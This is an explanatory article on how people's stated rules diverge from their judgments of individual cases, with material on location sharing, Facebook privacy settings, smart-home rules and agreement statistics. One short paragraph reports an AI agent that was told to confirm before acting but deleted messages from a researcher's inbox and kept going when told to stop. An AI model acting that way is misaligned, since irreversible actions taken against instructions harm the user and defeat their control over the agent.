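# The gap between people's stated general rules and their case-by-case judgments

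## What it means for a rule and a case judgment to disagree

People who state a general rule often reject its result in a particular case. For example, someone tells an AI assistant never to share their calendar. Later, their spouse asks the assistant whether the person is free on Thursday evening, and the person is annoyed when the assistant refuses to answer. The assistant followed the instruction exactly, but the person does not want the instruction to cover this request, even though they gave it without exceptions and may still think it is a good one.

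Researchers have measured this gap in privacy settings for location sharing and social networks, smart-home rules, email and comment filters, moral principles, policies for allocating donated food and kidneys, and phone app permissions. The newest evidence concerns AI agents, programs that act for a person across email, files and payments. Many agents follow standing instructions, which are rules that a person sets in advance and that apply until the person changes them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a common form, in which the user marks a kind of action "allow", "ask" or "never", and notes that such rules may not fit later cases.

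### Definitions

A stated rule is a general instruction or principle that a person gives before seeing the cases it covers. A case judgment is the same person's verdict on one concrete case. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the rule gives the same outcome as the person's judgment. If 50 people ask to see someone's calendar and the owner would refuse 40 of them, the rule "never share" has an agreement rate of 80%.

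The other ten refusals are wrong blocks, in which the rule stops something the person would accept. A wrong allow is the opposite error, in which the rule permits something the person would refuse. "Never share" permits nothing, so it cannot produce a wrong allow. "Share with anyone at my company" can produce both errors, because it includes a colleague the owner distrusts and excludes the spouse.

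Both errors arise because a rule covers a class of events rather than a single one. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) uses the restaurant sign "No dogs allowed" as an example. The sign is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it lets in bears and pigs. Schauer adds that the two errors are not equivalent. An official who admits the guide dog seems to claim less authority than one who extends the ban to bears, though this ordering depends on which mistakes one fears more. The ordering may well reverse for an assistant, because letting the spouse through discloses something the owner cannot take back, whereas wrongly withholding a contact list may lead only to an extra question.

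Disliking a rule's outcome does not always mean wanting an exception. A parent may hate enforcing a bedtime on a child's birthday and still do it, because exceptions would weaken the rule. Schauer distinguishes treating a rule as a rule of thumb, to be set aside whenever following it would not serve its purpose, from treating it as entrenched, which means having a reason to follow it even when the result looks wrong. A middle position is to decide each case on all the considerations, including the value of having the rule. The same person may therefore give different answers when a researcher asks "Would you share this with your spouse?" and "Should the assistant have broken your rule?"

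### Disobedience, and the gap between saying and doing

An assistant can also fail by ignoring a rule. In Yan's account, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. Here the stated rule and the case judgment agreed, since both required the agent to wait. Stricter enforcement would have helped that researcher, but it would only make the calendar assistant refuse the spouse more reliably.

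The gap between what people say and what they do is also a separate matter. Privacy researchers call one version of it the privacy paradox: people say they are concerned about their privacy but readily disclose personal information. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, attributes the apparent inconsistency to uncertainty about risk. The privacy paradox compares a statement with conduct, which habit and haste can also shape, whereas a stated rule and a case judgment are both verdicts about what should happen. Suppose someone has a rule against posting holiday photos, believes they should follow it for today's photo, and posts the photo anyway. They have not done what they say they should, but their rule and their case judgment agree. The distinction is less clear when a researcher treats a live decision, such as pressing "approve", as the case judgment, because haste can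 then affect the verdict itself.

### Five sources of disagreement

The refusal that annoyed the calendar's owner could have come about in five ways.

1. Nobody foresaw the case. The owner was thinking of salespeople and colleagues, and the spouse never came to mind. Careful drafting reduces such gaps but cannot close them. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly, Schauer observes, may fit badly in circumstances that nobody could have imagined when writing it.

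2. The rule language was too poor. A rule language is the set of conditions that a system lets people use in a rule, such as person, time, place or keyword. If the calendar offers only "everyone" and "no one", the owner may have had the spouse in mind from the start and picked the nearest option.

3. The owner made an error in writing the rule. They meant to exempt the spouse and selected the wrong contact, or wrote "and" where they needed "or". The language was adequate, and the owner would correct the rule on rereading it.

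4. The owner changed their mind. On the day they gave the rule they would have refused the spouse as well, perhaps because they were planning a surprise party. The party is now over.

5. The owner's case judgments are inconsistent. They would share on Tuesday and refuse on Wednesday, having learned nothing in between. Some of this is real wavering, and some consists of slips, such as pressing the wrong button. No fixed rule can match both answers to the same request.

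An observer who sees only the refusal and the annoyance cannot tell which of these happened. Asking again helps to distinguish a change of mind from inconsistency. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) put the same cases to the same people a third time, reasoning that if people change a judgment for reasons, the change should generally last. Offering the owner more conditions to choose from would show whether the rule language caused the disagreement. Lack of foresight is harder to establish afterwards, because an owner who reports never having considered the spouse may have forgotten doing so.

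### Base rates

The agreement rate alone is a misleading measure of how well a rule serves its author, partly because of the base rate, the share of cases that call for each outcome.

Suppose a person would keep 65 of 100 comments on their page and remove 35. A rule that removes nothing agrees with the person 65% of the time, even though it is useless as a filter. All 35 of its errors are comments it wrongly allows. A keyword rule might instead remove 30 comments, 20 that the person would remove and 10 that they would keep. It agrees with the person on those 20 and on 55 of the 70 comments it keeps, or 75% of the time, which is only ten percentage points better than removing nothing.

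Cohen's kappa is a common correction for chance agreement. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement rate, then divides the result by the largest possible gain over chance. In the example, a rule that removes 30% of comments at random would agree with the person on 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 56% of them. Kappa for the keyword rule is therefore (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.43. For the rule that does nothing, it is zero. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) uses kappa for the same reason when comparing a reader's repeated attempts to divide a text into segments. Most lines do not begin a segment in either attempt, so two attempts would agree on most lines even if the reader placed the boundaries at random.

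Kappa still counts wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked items alike. Studies of filters often report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of removed items that should have been removed, here 20 of 30. Recall is the share of items the filter should have removed that it did remove, here 20 of 35.

### Noise

The agreement rate can also be low because a person's case judgments are inconsistent. Retest consistency is how often a person gives the same verdict when shown the same case again. Shvets notes that researchers measure it far less often than agreement between people, yet without it nobody can tell how high an agreement rate a rule could have reached.

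Suppose that a person has a stable preference about each case, and that each verdict they give matches this preference with probability q. Two verdicts on one case are the same if both match the preference, which has probability q², or if both depart from it, which has probability (1 − q)². Retest consistency is therefore

q² + (1 − q)².

If a person repeats their verdict 82% of the time, the equation gives q = 0.9. (It also gives q = 0.1, which would mean that the person usually answers against their own preference.) A perfect rule, one that always produced the preferred outcome, would agree with only about 90% of the person's verdicts. The other 10% are errors in the verdicts, so changing the rule would not remove them. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) use the same arithmetic in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, but with an error rate e = 1 − q, so that two answers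 differ with probability 2e(1 − e). In their worked example, 32% of answers reverse, which implies e = 0.2 and would limit a perfect rule to 80% agreement.

A limit of this kind is called a noise ceiling. The term also covers limits caused by differences between people. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), for instance, estimates a ceiling for models that make one prediction for participants who answered differently. For a single person's rule, the ceiling is higher than the person's retest consistency. The perfect rule in the example adds no errors of its own, so it matches 90% of verdicts. The person matches their own earlier verdicts only 82% of the time because the second verdict can also contain an error.

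Noise also lowers the score of an imperfect rule. If a rule gives the preferred outcome in 80% of cases, and verdicts match the preferred outcome with probability q = 0.9, the rule will agree with 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of verdicts. The second term counts the cases where the rule and the verdict are both wrong and therefore agree. Base rates and noise together can leave a rule little room to improve on doing nothing. If doing nothing scores 65% and a perfect rule scores 90%, a rule that scores 80% has gained 15 of the 25 available points.

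These calculations assume yes/no verdicts, errors that are independent of each other and of the rule's mistakes, and a preference that does not change between the two askings. Real answers can violate each assumption. With three or more options, two mistaken verdicts need not be the same, so a given retest consistency implies a somewhat higher q. The ceiling looks too high when people remember and repeat their first answer, and too low when they change their mind. Because people can change their mind, Birnbaum and Bahra treat reversals within one block of trials as error but allow true preferences to differ between blocks.

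The formula also assumes that q is the same for every case, which is rarely realistic. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants who chose between kidney patients were less stable when the choice was close. Suppose a person never wavers on half of the cases and has a q of 0.7 on the other half. Their retest consistency is 79%, so the formula gives a ceiling of 88%, but the true ceiling is 85%. The paper also measures stability by how often participants gave their more frequent answer, which estimates q itself rather than retest consistency. A person who scores 90% on that measure would repeat a verdict only about 82% of the time.

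Birnbaum and Bahra use two imaginary people, Jane and Joe, to show why the pattern of disagreements matters more than their number. Each person faces 20 blocks of choices, and each block tests the same principle of rational choice twice. Jane violates the principle in 13 of the 40 tests and Joe in 12. Jane's two answers conflict in nine blocks, which implies an error rate of about 0.34. At that rate, errors alone should produce double violations in about 2.3 of the 20 blocks. She has two such blocks, so errors could account for all her violations. Joe's answers conflict in only four blocks, which implies an error rate of about 0.11. At that rate, errors alone should produce double violations in about 0.25 blocks, but he has four. Joe therefore really does reject the principle some of the time, even though he violates it slightly less often than Jane.

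## Privacy rules: location sharing and Facebook settings

In the 2000s Norman Sadeh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built PeopleFinder, an application that let people share the location of their phone or laptop with others. They asked users to write rules about who could see their location and also to judge individual requests, so their work shows how often the rules matched the judgments. This period of research, which included later work on Facebook, ended around 2012. The percentages describe early users and interfaces that no longer exist, and researchers have since turned to permissions for phone apps and AI agents. Three studies from 2025 provide a partial check on the older findings.

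### Writing rules for PeopleFinder

In a laboratory study, 19 people wrote rules for sharing their location, such as letting colleagues see it on weekdays during working hours. Each then judged 30 to 45 personalised scenarios, deciding whether they would reveal their location to the person asking. They could revise their rules as they went.

The rules that participants wrote at the start matched 59% of their judgments, and the rules as revised along the way matched 65%. The final rules, re-run on all the scenarios, still matched only 70%, and that figure is inflated because participants had revised the rules in response to some of the same scenarios.

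The gain of 11 points came without any new conditions in the rule language, so participants had at first left out things they could have expressed, either because they had not foreseen the cases or had made mistakes. The remaining 30 points are harder to explain and could reflect a poor rule language, uncorrected mistakes or inconsistent judgments.

*Understanding and Capturing People's Privacy Preferences in a Friend Finder Application* (Sadeh, 2008) reports that participants spent a little over five minutes on average writing their rules and less than two minutes revising them. Some spent far longer than others, but the accuracy of their rules correlated only slightly with either the time spent or the number of rules. Sadeh concludes that neither a lack of effort nor the interface was to blame for the inaccuracy.

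The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With 19 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Effort could also have helped each person without producing a correlation across the group, if people with complicated preferences wrote more rules and spent longer on them but ended up no more accurate than people with simple preferences.

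### Predicting a verdict from similar cases

Sadeh's team also tested a predictor that did not use the written rules. For each new request, it found the most similar past requests and predicted the owner's most common verdict on them. Its predictions matched 82% of judgments.

To see how such a vote works, suppose someone has the rule "colleagues may see my location on weekdays". On Thursday evening, while this person is in a restaurant, a colleague asks for their location. The rule allows the request. The predictor instead compares the request with five earlier ones, counting how many of three features match: the kind of person asking, the time and the place.

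| Earlier request | Matching features | Owner's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, weekday working hours, office | 1 | Allow |
| Colleague, weekday evening, home | 2 | Refuse |
| Friend, weekday evening, restaurant | 2 | Allow |
| Colleague, weekend, restaurant | 2 | Refuse |
| Sister, weekend, home | 0 | Allow |

The three most similar requests each have two matching features. Two were refused and one was allowed, so the predictor refuses. The refusal reflects the owner's reluctance to be found by colleagues outside work, which the owner never put into a rule. But the result depends on how many earlier requests are counted. Counting all five would lead the predictor to allow the request by three votes to two.

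Comparing the predictor with the initial rules is unfair because participants wrote those rules before seeing any scenarios, whereas the predictor learned from verdicts. The final rules are a fairer comparison because participants had seen the scenarios by then, but these rules still scored 12 points lower than the predictor. If the researchers tested the predictor only on verdicts it had not already used, then the noise ceiling, the limit that inconsistent verdicts place on how well any rule can score, was at least about 82%. In that case, inconsistency could explain at most 18 of the 30 points that the final rules lost, and the other 12 must have come from the rules.

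Machine learning was more accurate, but Sadeh describes it as a "black box" and warns that users are unlikely to understand the policies it gives them, which creates a vulnerability of its own. The team therefore also worked on software that suggests small changes to a person's existing rules, which the person can read and then accept or reject.

### Field trials with real requests

PeopleFinder then went through three field trials with more than 60 participants in total. The main results concern the 12 people whose locations others requested most. They received 1,314 requests, and their rules agreed with their verdicts 79% of the time. A learned classifier reached 91%, which would have cut errors by more than half. Sadeh notes that these figures include the benefits of auditing, in which users reviewed a log of past requests and gave feedback on the decisions.

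Rules thus did better in the field than in the laboratory, where even the final rules reached only 70%. Several differences between the settings could have contributed. Field users had more time to correct their rules and could see in the audit log where corrections were needed. They also had more reason to make them, because real people were asking for their real location. The 12 most active users may have been unusually satisfied, since someone whose rules worked badly could stop using the application. They also judged requests afterwards, when they could know whether a disclosure had caused trouble, whereas laboratory participants had to imagine the consequences.

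The mix of cases probably mattered as well. Real requests tend to come from the same few people in similar circumstances, while a set of scenarios can cover a much wider range. A rule that is right for 90% of routine requests and 50% of unusual ones would score 70% in a laboratory where half of the scenarios are routine, and 80% in the field if three-quarters of real requests are routine. A difference in the mix alone could produce a gap about as large as the one between PeopleFinder's final laboratory rules and its field rules.

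Hypothetical scenarios are therefore a poor way to estimate how often a rule will fail in daily life. They are better for finding the unusual requests that the rule handles badly, which might otherwise take months to appear. For someone who would be seriously harmed by one wrong disclosure, those cases may matter more than the rule's average failure rate.

Users also allowed more requests as the trials went on. Sadeh describes their rules as becoming more complex with experience, with more selective conditions for sharing. Users' preferences may have changed after they saw that disclosures did no harm, or they may have been willing to share all along and started with strict rules because these were the safest to write.

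We also can't assume that the final rules are the users' true preferences. In *Privacy Manipulation and Acclimation in a Location Sharing Application*, Wilson, Cranshaw and colleagues studied people who started with one of a few ready-made privacy profiles. Weeks later, the starting profile still influenced what people shared and what they said they preferred. A person who starts with a strict rule and relaxes it may end up with a different rule from someone who starts with a loose one.

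### The best possible policy in each rule language

PeopleFinder measured how well people's own rules worked, but not how well the best possible rules in the available rule language would have worked. Michael Benisch, also at Carnegie Mellon, and colleagues developed a way to measure this. They collected people's judgments about individual cases without asking for rules, then computed the set of rules that would have served each person best.

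A pilot by Benisch, Kelley and colleagues (2009) followed 30 people for a week and found that richer rule languages did significantly better. *When Are Users Comfortable Sharing Locations with Advertisers?* (Kelley, Benisch and colleagues, 2010) describes a longer study, which followed 27 people, mostly students, for three weeks in November 2009. Participants carried a phone that recorded their movements. Once a day they visited a website that showed each place where they had spent more than 15 minutes, and said whether they would have been comfortable sharing their location there with several groups, including advertisers. Their answers covered more than 7,500 hours.

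The researchers then scored possible policies against these answers. A policy gained credit for each hour that it correctly revealed and lost c times as much for each hour that it revealed against the person's wishes:

score = hours rightly revealed − c × hours wrongly revealed.

The number c is the penalty for a wrong allow. At c = 1, one wrongly revealed hour cancels one rightly revealed hour. At c = 100, the best policy reveals almost nothing that the person wants to keep private. A wrong block has no penalty beyond the lost hour of credit.

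Kelley and Benisch's team computed the best policy in each of six rule languages. The simplest, opt-in, allowed only two choices, always share or never share. The others let a rule specify a time span, separate time spans for weekdays and weekends, an area on the map, or combinations of place and time.

In an invented example, a person says whether they would share their location with one group during each of 100 hours. They would share it for the 32 hours they spend at the office on weekdays between 9 and 5. They would not share it during eight hours of private appointments, one in each hour of the working day across the week, or during 10 hours at the office at the weekend and 50 hours at home. The table compares one rule in each of four languages.

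| Rule language | Rule | Hours rightly revealed | Hours wrongly revealed | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Share never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time and type of day | Share on weekdays, 9 to 5 | 32 | 8 | 24 | −128 |
| Place | Share at the office | 32 | 10 | 22 | −168 |
| Place, time and type of day | Share at the office on weekdays, 9 to 5 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

At c = 1, each of these is the best rule in its language. At c = 20, if the language can't combine place and time in one rule, the best policy is to share nothing. A narrower time span would not help, because every hour of the working day contains a private appointment on some day of the week. A person limited to such a language therefore loses all 32 hours of wanted sharing, however carefully they write the rule. If they have the richest language but write "share at the office", the 10 wrongly revealed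 hours at the weekend are their own mistake.

The results for advertisers resemble this example. When c was 15 or more, the languages that combined place and time allowed nearly three times as much sharing as opt-in. Most people could benefit without a long list of rules. At c = 100, a single rule combining place, time and type of day allowed almost three times as much sharing as opt-in. These rules helped because participants would have shared with advertisers 55% of the time at their second most visited place but only 29% at their most visited place, probably their home, and a single yes or no fits both places badly.

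The size of the advantage depends on c, which the study did not measure directly. On a seven-point scale, participants gave an average of 4.74 for how bad it would be if advertisers saw a location they wanted to keep private, and 1.67 for how bad it would be if advertisers could not see a location they wanted to share. These ratings support a higher penalty for unwanted sharing, but they do not show that an hour of it is 15 or 100 times as important as an hour of wanted sharing.

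In *A Comparative Study of Location-sharing Privacy Preferences in the U.S. and China*, Lin, Benisch and colleagues (2012) similarly report that, for the wider set of recipients, Benisch found that settings based on time of day, day of week and location could increase sharing overall. Their own study put similar daily questions to 59 students in Beijing and Pittsburgh. Who was asking mattered most. American students would have shared their location with close friends and family 81% of the time, but with advertisers only 21%. The two groups differed in their need for other conditions. When the recipient was the university community, Chinese participants chose to share for only part of a visit about 15% of the time, while American participants almost never did. One Chinese participant did not want classmates or staff to see their location after 6 pm, even when they were still on campus.

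Lin and colleagues also let participants share a less exact location, such as a neighbourhood or city. Participants often chose these intermediate levels, so a yes/no question had made them choose more or less sharing than they wanted. A researcher who asks only for yes or no can therefore underestimate how much a richer language for privacy rules would help, because the answers don't record these intermediate preferences.

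The best-policy method compares the rules a person writes with the best rules possible in the same language, and attributes the gap to the person. But its estimate of how well the best rules perform is optimistic, because it selects rules using three weeks of answers and then scores them on the same answers. Some of the rules may therefore fit accidents of those weeks or inconsistent answers. A person writing rules in advance could match this score only by luck. Limiting the number of rules reduces the problem, because a policy with a separate rule for each visit could reproduce every answer, including mistakes.

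A richer rule language also makes it possible for rules to match people's judgments more closely, but people may not write rules that do. PeopleFinder offered more than a simple on/off choice, yet initial rules matched only 59% of laboratory judgments. Benisch's participants wrote no rules, so their results do not show how much of the potential gain people would have achieved themselves.

### Facebook settings and sharing intentions

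Facebook users had already set rules for a large collection of their own posts through their privacy settings. *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, by Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin, compared these settings with the sharing intentions of 65 Columbia University students in late 2010. Of these students, 95% believed their settings reflected their attitude to privacy.

Each participant first filled in a table with 12 categories of information, such as family, alcohol and religion, and four audiences: friends, friends of friends, members of the university network, and strangers. For each of the 48 combinations, they said whether they wanted to show the information, wanted to hide it, or did not care. An application then sorted their posts into categories by keyword and used four test profiles to check which audiences could see them. Where a setting conflicted with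 an intention, the application displayed the posts and asked the participant whether the conflict was a real violation.

Every participant confirmed at least one violation. Among them, 94% had at least one post that was visible to an audience they wanted to hide it from (a wrong allow), and 85% had at least one that was hidden from an audience they wanted to reach (a wrong block). Participants confirmed 778 wrong allows and 413 wrong blocks, for a total of 1,191 violations and an average of 18 each.

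Even if violations were rare, most people would have at least one. If each of the 48 combinations had an independent 5% chance of containing a violation, about 91% of people would have one or more. The average of 18 is therefore stronger evidence of a widespread problem than the finding that everyone had a violation. It still doesn't give an agreement rate, because a single wrong post made a whole combination count as a violation, even if the settings for all the other posts in it were right. However, the researchers regard their total as an underestimate, because the application examined only text and counted many wrong posts in one combination as one violation.

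The study also compares participants' privacy settings, their table of intentions, and their confirmations of violations. The first two are both sets of rules, since "hide alcohol from strangers" is a general instruction that covers posts the participant may have forgotten. Only the confirmation step resembles a case judgment, and it came after the participant had stated an intention and the application had pointed out a conflict. Some participants may have confirmed a violation to remain consistent with their earlier answer.

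The limits of Facebook's settings probably caused some of the violations. The settings depended mainly on the type of item, such as a photo or status update, whereas participants' intentions depended on its subject. Someone who wanted strangers to see posts about their studies but not posts about drinking had to choose an audience for each post, because no general setting could express this. The researchers could not tell how many violations arose this way and recommend interviews to find the causes.

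Participants planned no action on 76% of confirmed violations. While 58% said they would act on at least one, 97% planned to leave at least one alone. They planned to act on 30% of the errors that allowed access and 15% of those that blocked it. In the location study, people also rated wrongly allowing access as worse than wrongly blocking it.

People may refuse to fix an error because it hardly matters to them, fixing it takes too much work, or they do not know how. Johnson (2012), in *Toward Usable Access Control for End-users*, found that users did care who saw their content. In a later experiment, Johnson told participants who was viewing their content, asked them directly about their preferences, and gave them specific instructions for changing their settings. Some participants then made changes, though others did not, even with this much help. Indifference therefore does not fully explain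 why people refuse to fix errors.

### Privacy settings in 2025

Facebook has redesigned its privacy controls several times since 2010. In *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*, Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to read 18 settings from the accounts of 195 users. They asked users what they expected each setting to be, then showed them the actual one. Every participant was wrong about at least one setting, and they often expected their settings to be more restrictive than they were. This supports the older finding that people have less privacy than they think. But the study measures a different gap, since people can be content with a setting they misremembered or dislike what a correctly remembered setting does to a particular post.

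A more important problem is that Madejski and colleagues did not separate defaults from deliberate choices, so an unknown share of the violations they found may involve no rule of the participant's own. The platform sets the default, and a person who has never seen it has not stated a rule. Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Social Media Privacy*, surveyed 541 users of six platforms about nine common settings and found that 80% had never seen at least one of the settings and 92% wanted at least one to be more private than the platform's default. The PeopleFinder results do not have this problem, because participants wrote the rules themselves.

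In another experiment, reported in *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (2025), participants judged individual pictures instead of stating general rules. They rated how likely they were to share a picture and then chose whether to share it in two rounds. In 57 of the 223 cases rated "very unlikely", they shared the picture both times. With "unsure" ratings excluded, the published counts imply that ratings matched first-round choices in 335 of 506 cases (66%). Predicting a refusal every time would have been correct in 60% of cases. Agreement corrected for chance was low (kappa of about 0.26).

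Wavering is unlikely to explain the mismatch, since participants made the same choice in both rounds in 92% of cases, though some may have repeated a choice they remembered. The paper attributes the mismatch to the privacy paradox. The auction format may also have given participants reasons to share that were unrelated to their view of the picture. Participants rated particular pictures and made their choices in a game, so the result is closer to a gap between what people say and what they do than to a conflict between a general rule and a case judgment.

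## Smart-home rules

Smart-home rules often do things that the people who wrote them did not want. Most of these failures are weak evidence of a conflict between a person's rule and their judgment of a case, because the person wanted the same thing throughout and wrote the rule incorrectly. In a smaller number of failures, what the person wants depends on circumstances they had not considered, or on what other members of the household want.

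A smart-home rule is usually a trigger-action rule, which has the form "if this happens, do that." Services such as IFTTT (short for "if this, then that") and Samsung's SmartThings let people without programming experience write such rules for lights, locks and heating. Unlike a privacy rule, which permits or refuses someone else's request, a trigger-action rule starts an action by itself. It can therefore act when the person would not want it to, which corresponds to a wrong allow, or fail to act when they would, which corresponds to a wrong block.

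### Events and states

An event happens at one moment, such as the door opening, while a state lasts for a while, such as the door being open. In *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces to End User Error*, Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019) give the example of someone who wants an email whenever they get to work on time and writes "If I arrive at work and it is 9am, then send myself an email". If the system treats both conditions as events, it sends the email only when the person arrives at exactly 9am. When a rule combines two states instead, it is unclear whether the system should act once, when both become true, or keep acting for as long as they are true.

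In a doctoral thesis on trigger-action rules, Andrao discusses a rule that switches on the light if someone is in the kitchen and it is dark outside. The rule could mean that the light comes on when someone enters while it is dark, or when darkness falls while someone is there. A system could also check both conditions continuously. The table shows whether the light is on at each point in an invented evening under each reading.

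| Time | What happens | Wanted | Someone enters while it is dark | It gets dark while someone is there | Both conditions, checked continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:30 | A resident enters in daylight | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 18:00 | It gets dark | On | Off | On | On |
| 18:20 | The resident turns off the light, if it is on | Off | Off | Off | On |
| 19:00 | The resident leaves | Off | Off | Off | On |
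| 19:30 | The resident returns | On | On | Off | On |
| 23:00 | The resident goes to bed | Off | On | Off | On |

Under all three readings of the rule, the resident wants the light to come on when the kitchen becomes both dark and occupied, to stay off if they switch it off, and to go off when they leave. But the agreement rate is four out of six under the first reading, five under the second and three under the third. A researcher who saw only the rule and the resident's complaints could easily conclude, wrongly, that the two conflict.

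Under every reading, the rule only switches the light on, so the light stays on when the resident leaves. Palekar and colleagues call this a lack of action reversal. The resident needs three rules: switch on when someone enters while it is dark, switch on when it gets dark while someone is there, and switch off when the kitchen becomes empty. *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (2024) notes that users usually treat related rules like these as branches of one rule, and this may lead them to overlook one.

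### Reading and writing the rules

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, highlighted the difference between events and states. In their two user studies, people interpreted trigger-action rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules to produce a desired behaviour. They also distinguished instantaneous actions, such as sending a message, from extended actions and from sustained actions, such as switching on a light, which last until something reverses them.

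*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019) tested whether people could predict what a faulty rule would do. It identified ten classes of bug, related to control flow, timing and users' mistaken expectations. Each of 153 online participants saw finished rules that combined two events, two states, or an event and a state. Half of the rules contained a bug. Most of the ten classes of bug made a rule's behaviour harder for participants to predict. Someone who rereads their own faulty rule may therefore see nothing wrong with it.

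In an earlier, more encouraging study, Ur and colleagues (2014) compared two interfaces modelled on IFTTT, one for simple rules and one that allowed several triggers. More than 200 people took part and, according to Andrao, quickly learned to combine triggers whether or not they could program. This result is compatible with the later studies. People can easily choose "someone is in the kitchen" and "it is dark outside" from a menu, but the finished rule looks the same whichever meaning they intend.

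Ur and colleagues also found that some of the triggers people wanted referred to a physical sensor, such as one that detects motion, while others referred to activities or situations, such as nobody being in the room, or to vague conditions, such as the water being too hot. *Addressing the Need to Capture Scenarios, Intentions and Preferences* (Funk, Chen and colleagues, 2018) observes that the tools of the time supported only the sensor triggers well. A person who wants the light off when the room is empty may have to write "when motion stops" instead, which also turns the light off when someone is sitting still.

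In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025) studied 85 non-programmers. Participants tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states, but "when" may be no better than "if" at helping people tell events from states.

Rules can still be ambiguous when people describe them in their own words. Andrao describes RuleBot, a chatbot that turns ordinary sentences into trigger-action rules. Gallo and Paternò (2022) asked ten people to create rules with it, and 20 of the 40 rules contained an error in the choice between event and state. In a later study with 16 participants, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that ambiguous words in the user's text had led the system to swap an event and a state. A more capable language model would translate more accurately, but the sentence about the kitchen light would still have several readings, and the model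 would have to guess which one the person meant or ask.

### Repairing faulty rules

If people's only difficulty is predicting what rules will do, they might be able to fix the rules after seeing them fail. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* with 30 people, who spent a total of 84 hours in a simulated smart home. Each participant received five sets of rules that nearly worked. In one, a light came on even when it was already bright; in another, the entrance gate sometimes stayed open at night. Participants saw each fault in the simulator and then tried to fix the rules. Ten edited the rules by hand, and the other 20 used one of two tools that suggested repairs.

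Most attempts to edit rules by hand failed. At most 12 of the 50 produced a completely correct repair, and five of those were for the easiest task, which only required changing a rule's time from 6:20 pm to 4 pm.

The simulator's rules had the form "IF an event happens, WHILE a state holds, THEN act". In 21 of the 50 attempts, participants misunderstood these parts, often by mistaking an event for a state or the reverse, and none of the 21 produced a correct repair. For example, some people added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to a rule, thinking it would make the rule also run at 10pm. Instead, it stopped the rule from running at almost all other times. A tutorial had explained the difference between events and states beforehand, but the paper's description of that tutorial reverses the two, assigning states to IF and events to WHILE.

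At least 17 of the 29 attempts without this misunderstanding also fell short. Some participants did not know that a useful sensor existed or mistook motion detectors for sensors that register a person's presence. Others assumed that one rule could cancel another. In one task, a rule opened a blind whenever the brightness fell below a certain level, which sometimes happened at night. Some participants added a rule to close the blind at 10 pm, but the first rule still applied after then, so a later fall in brightness would open the blind again.

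The more successful tool asked participants to mark, on a timeline of past events, when a device should have acted or should not have. The software then searched for changes that would correct more than 30% of the marked moments, such as adding a condition or deleting a rule. It ranked the candidates by replaying the history with each change in place:

score = missing actions supplied + unwanted actions prevented − other actions cancelled − 0.25 × other actions added.

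Suppose a blind opened 24 times and the resident marked four of them as unwanted. Deleting the rule would prevent those four openings but also cancel the other 20, for a score of −16. Adding a condition that prevents three unwanted openings and cancels one other would score 2. The penalty for added actions is low because an unmarked moment does not reliably show that the person wanted nothing to happen. In the pilot studies, people often accepted added actions at moments they had forgotten to mark.

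With this tool, people could repair rules they did not fully understand. Participants misunderstood the parts of a rule in 23 attempts, and 14 of these still ended in a correct repair. The tool did significantly better than hand editing in three of the five tasks, but it took about 11 minutes per task instead of five. One participant also rejected a correct repair because she thought an extra WHILE condition would make the blind open more often.

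These results show how hard it is to turn a wish into working rules, but not how often people reject their own rules. The researchers wrote the faulty rules and set the goals, so failed repairs are not evidence that participants' own rules conflicted with their judgments. Brackenbury and colleagues asked participants what a rule would do, not whether they would want it. Neither study gives an agreement rate like those Sadeh reported for people's own location-sharing rules.

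### Rules derived from what residents do

Software can also infer which actions people want from what they do by hand, as the second tool in Zhang and colleagues' study did. If a blind opened automatically and the resident closed it within a minute, the tool treated the opening as a mistake. Participants who misunderstood the parts of a rule still made a correct repair in 12 of 20 attempts. But the tool did significantly better than hand editing in only one of the five tasks. It offered little help when the resident was asleep or away during the fault, because nobody corrected the device.

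*Trace2TAP* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to homes that have no rules yet. The software takes a time-stamped log of sensor readings and manual actions and searches for trigger-action rules that would have produced those actions. If a resident often switches on the hall lamp soon after the front door opens in the evening, it might propose "If the front door opens while it is after 6 pm, switch on the hall lamp". Like Sadeh's predictor for location requests, the method starts from individual cases rather than from a rule the person wrote, but it produces a rule that the resident can read.

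Switch presses are actions that don't necessarily reflect a resident's considered judgment. A resident may leave a light on because the switch is across the room, or turn it off out of habit. The log also contains no reasons, so a rule derived from it may rely on something that only happened to coincide with what the resident cared about. If the resident always came home after dark during the weeks of logging, the hall-lamp rule could be based on either the hour or the darkness, and these would give different results in summer, when it is still light at that hour.

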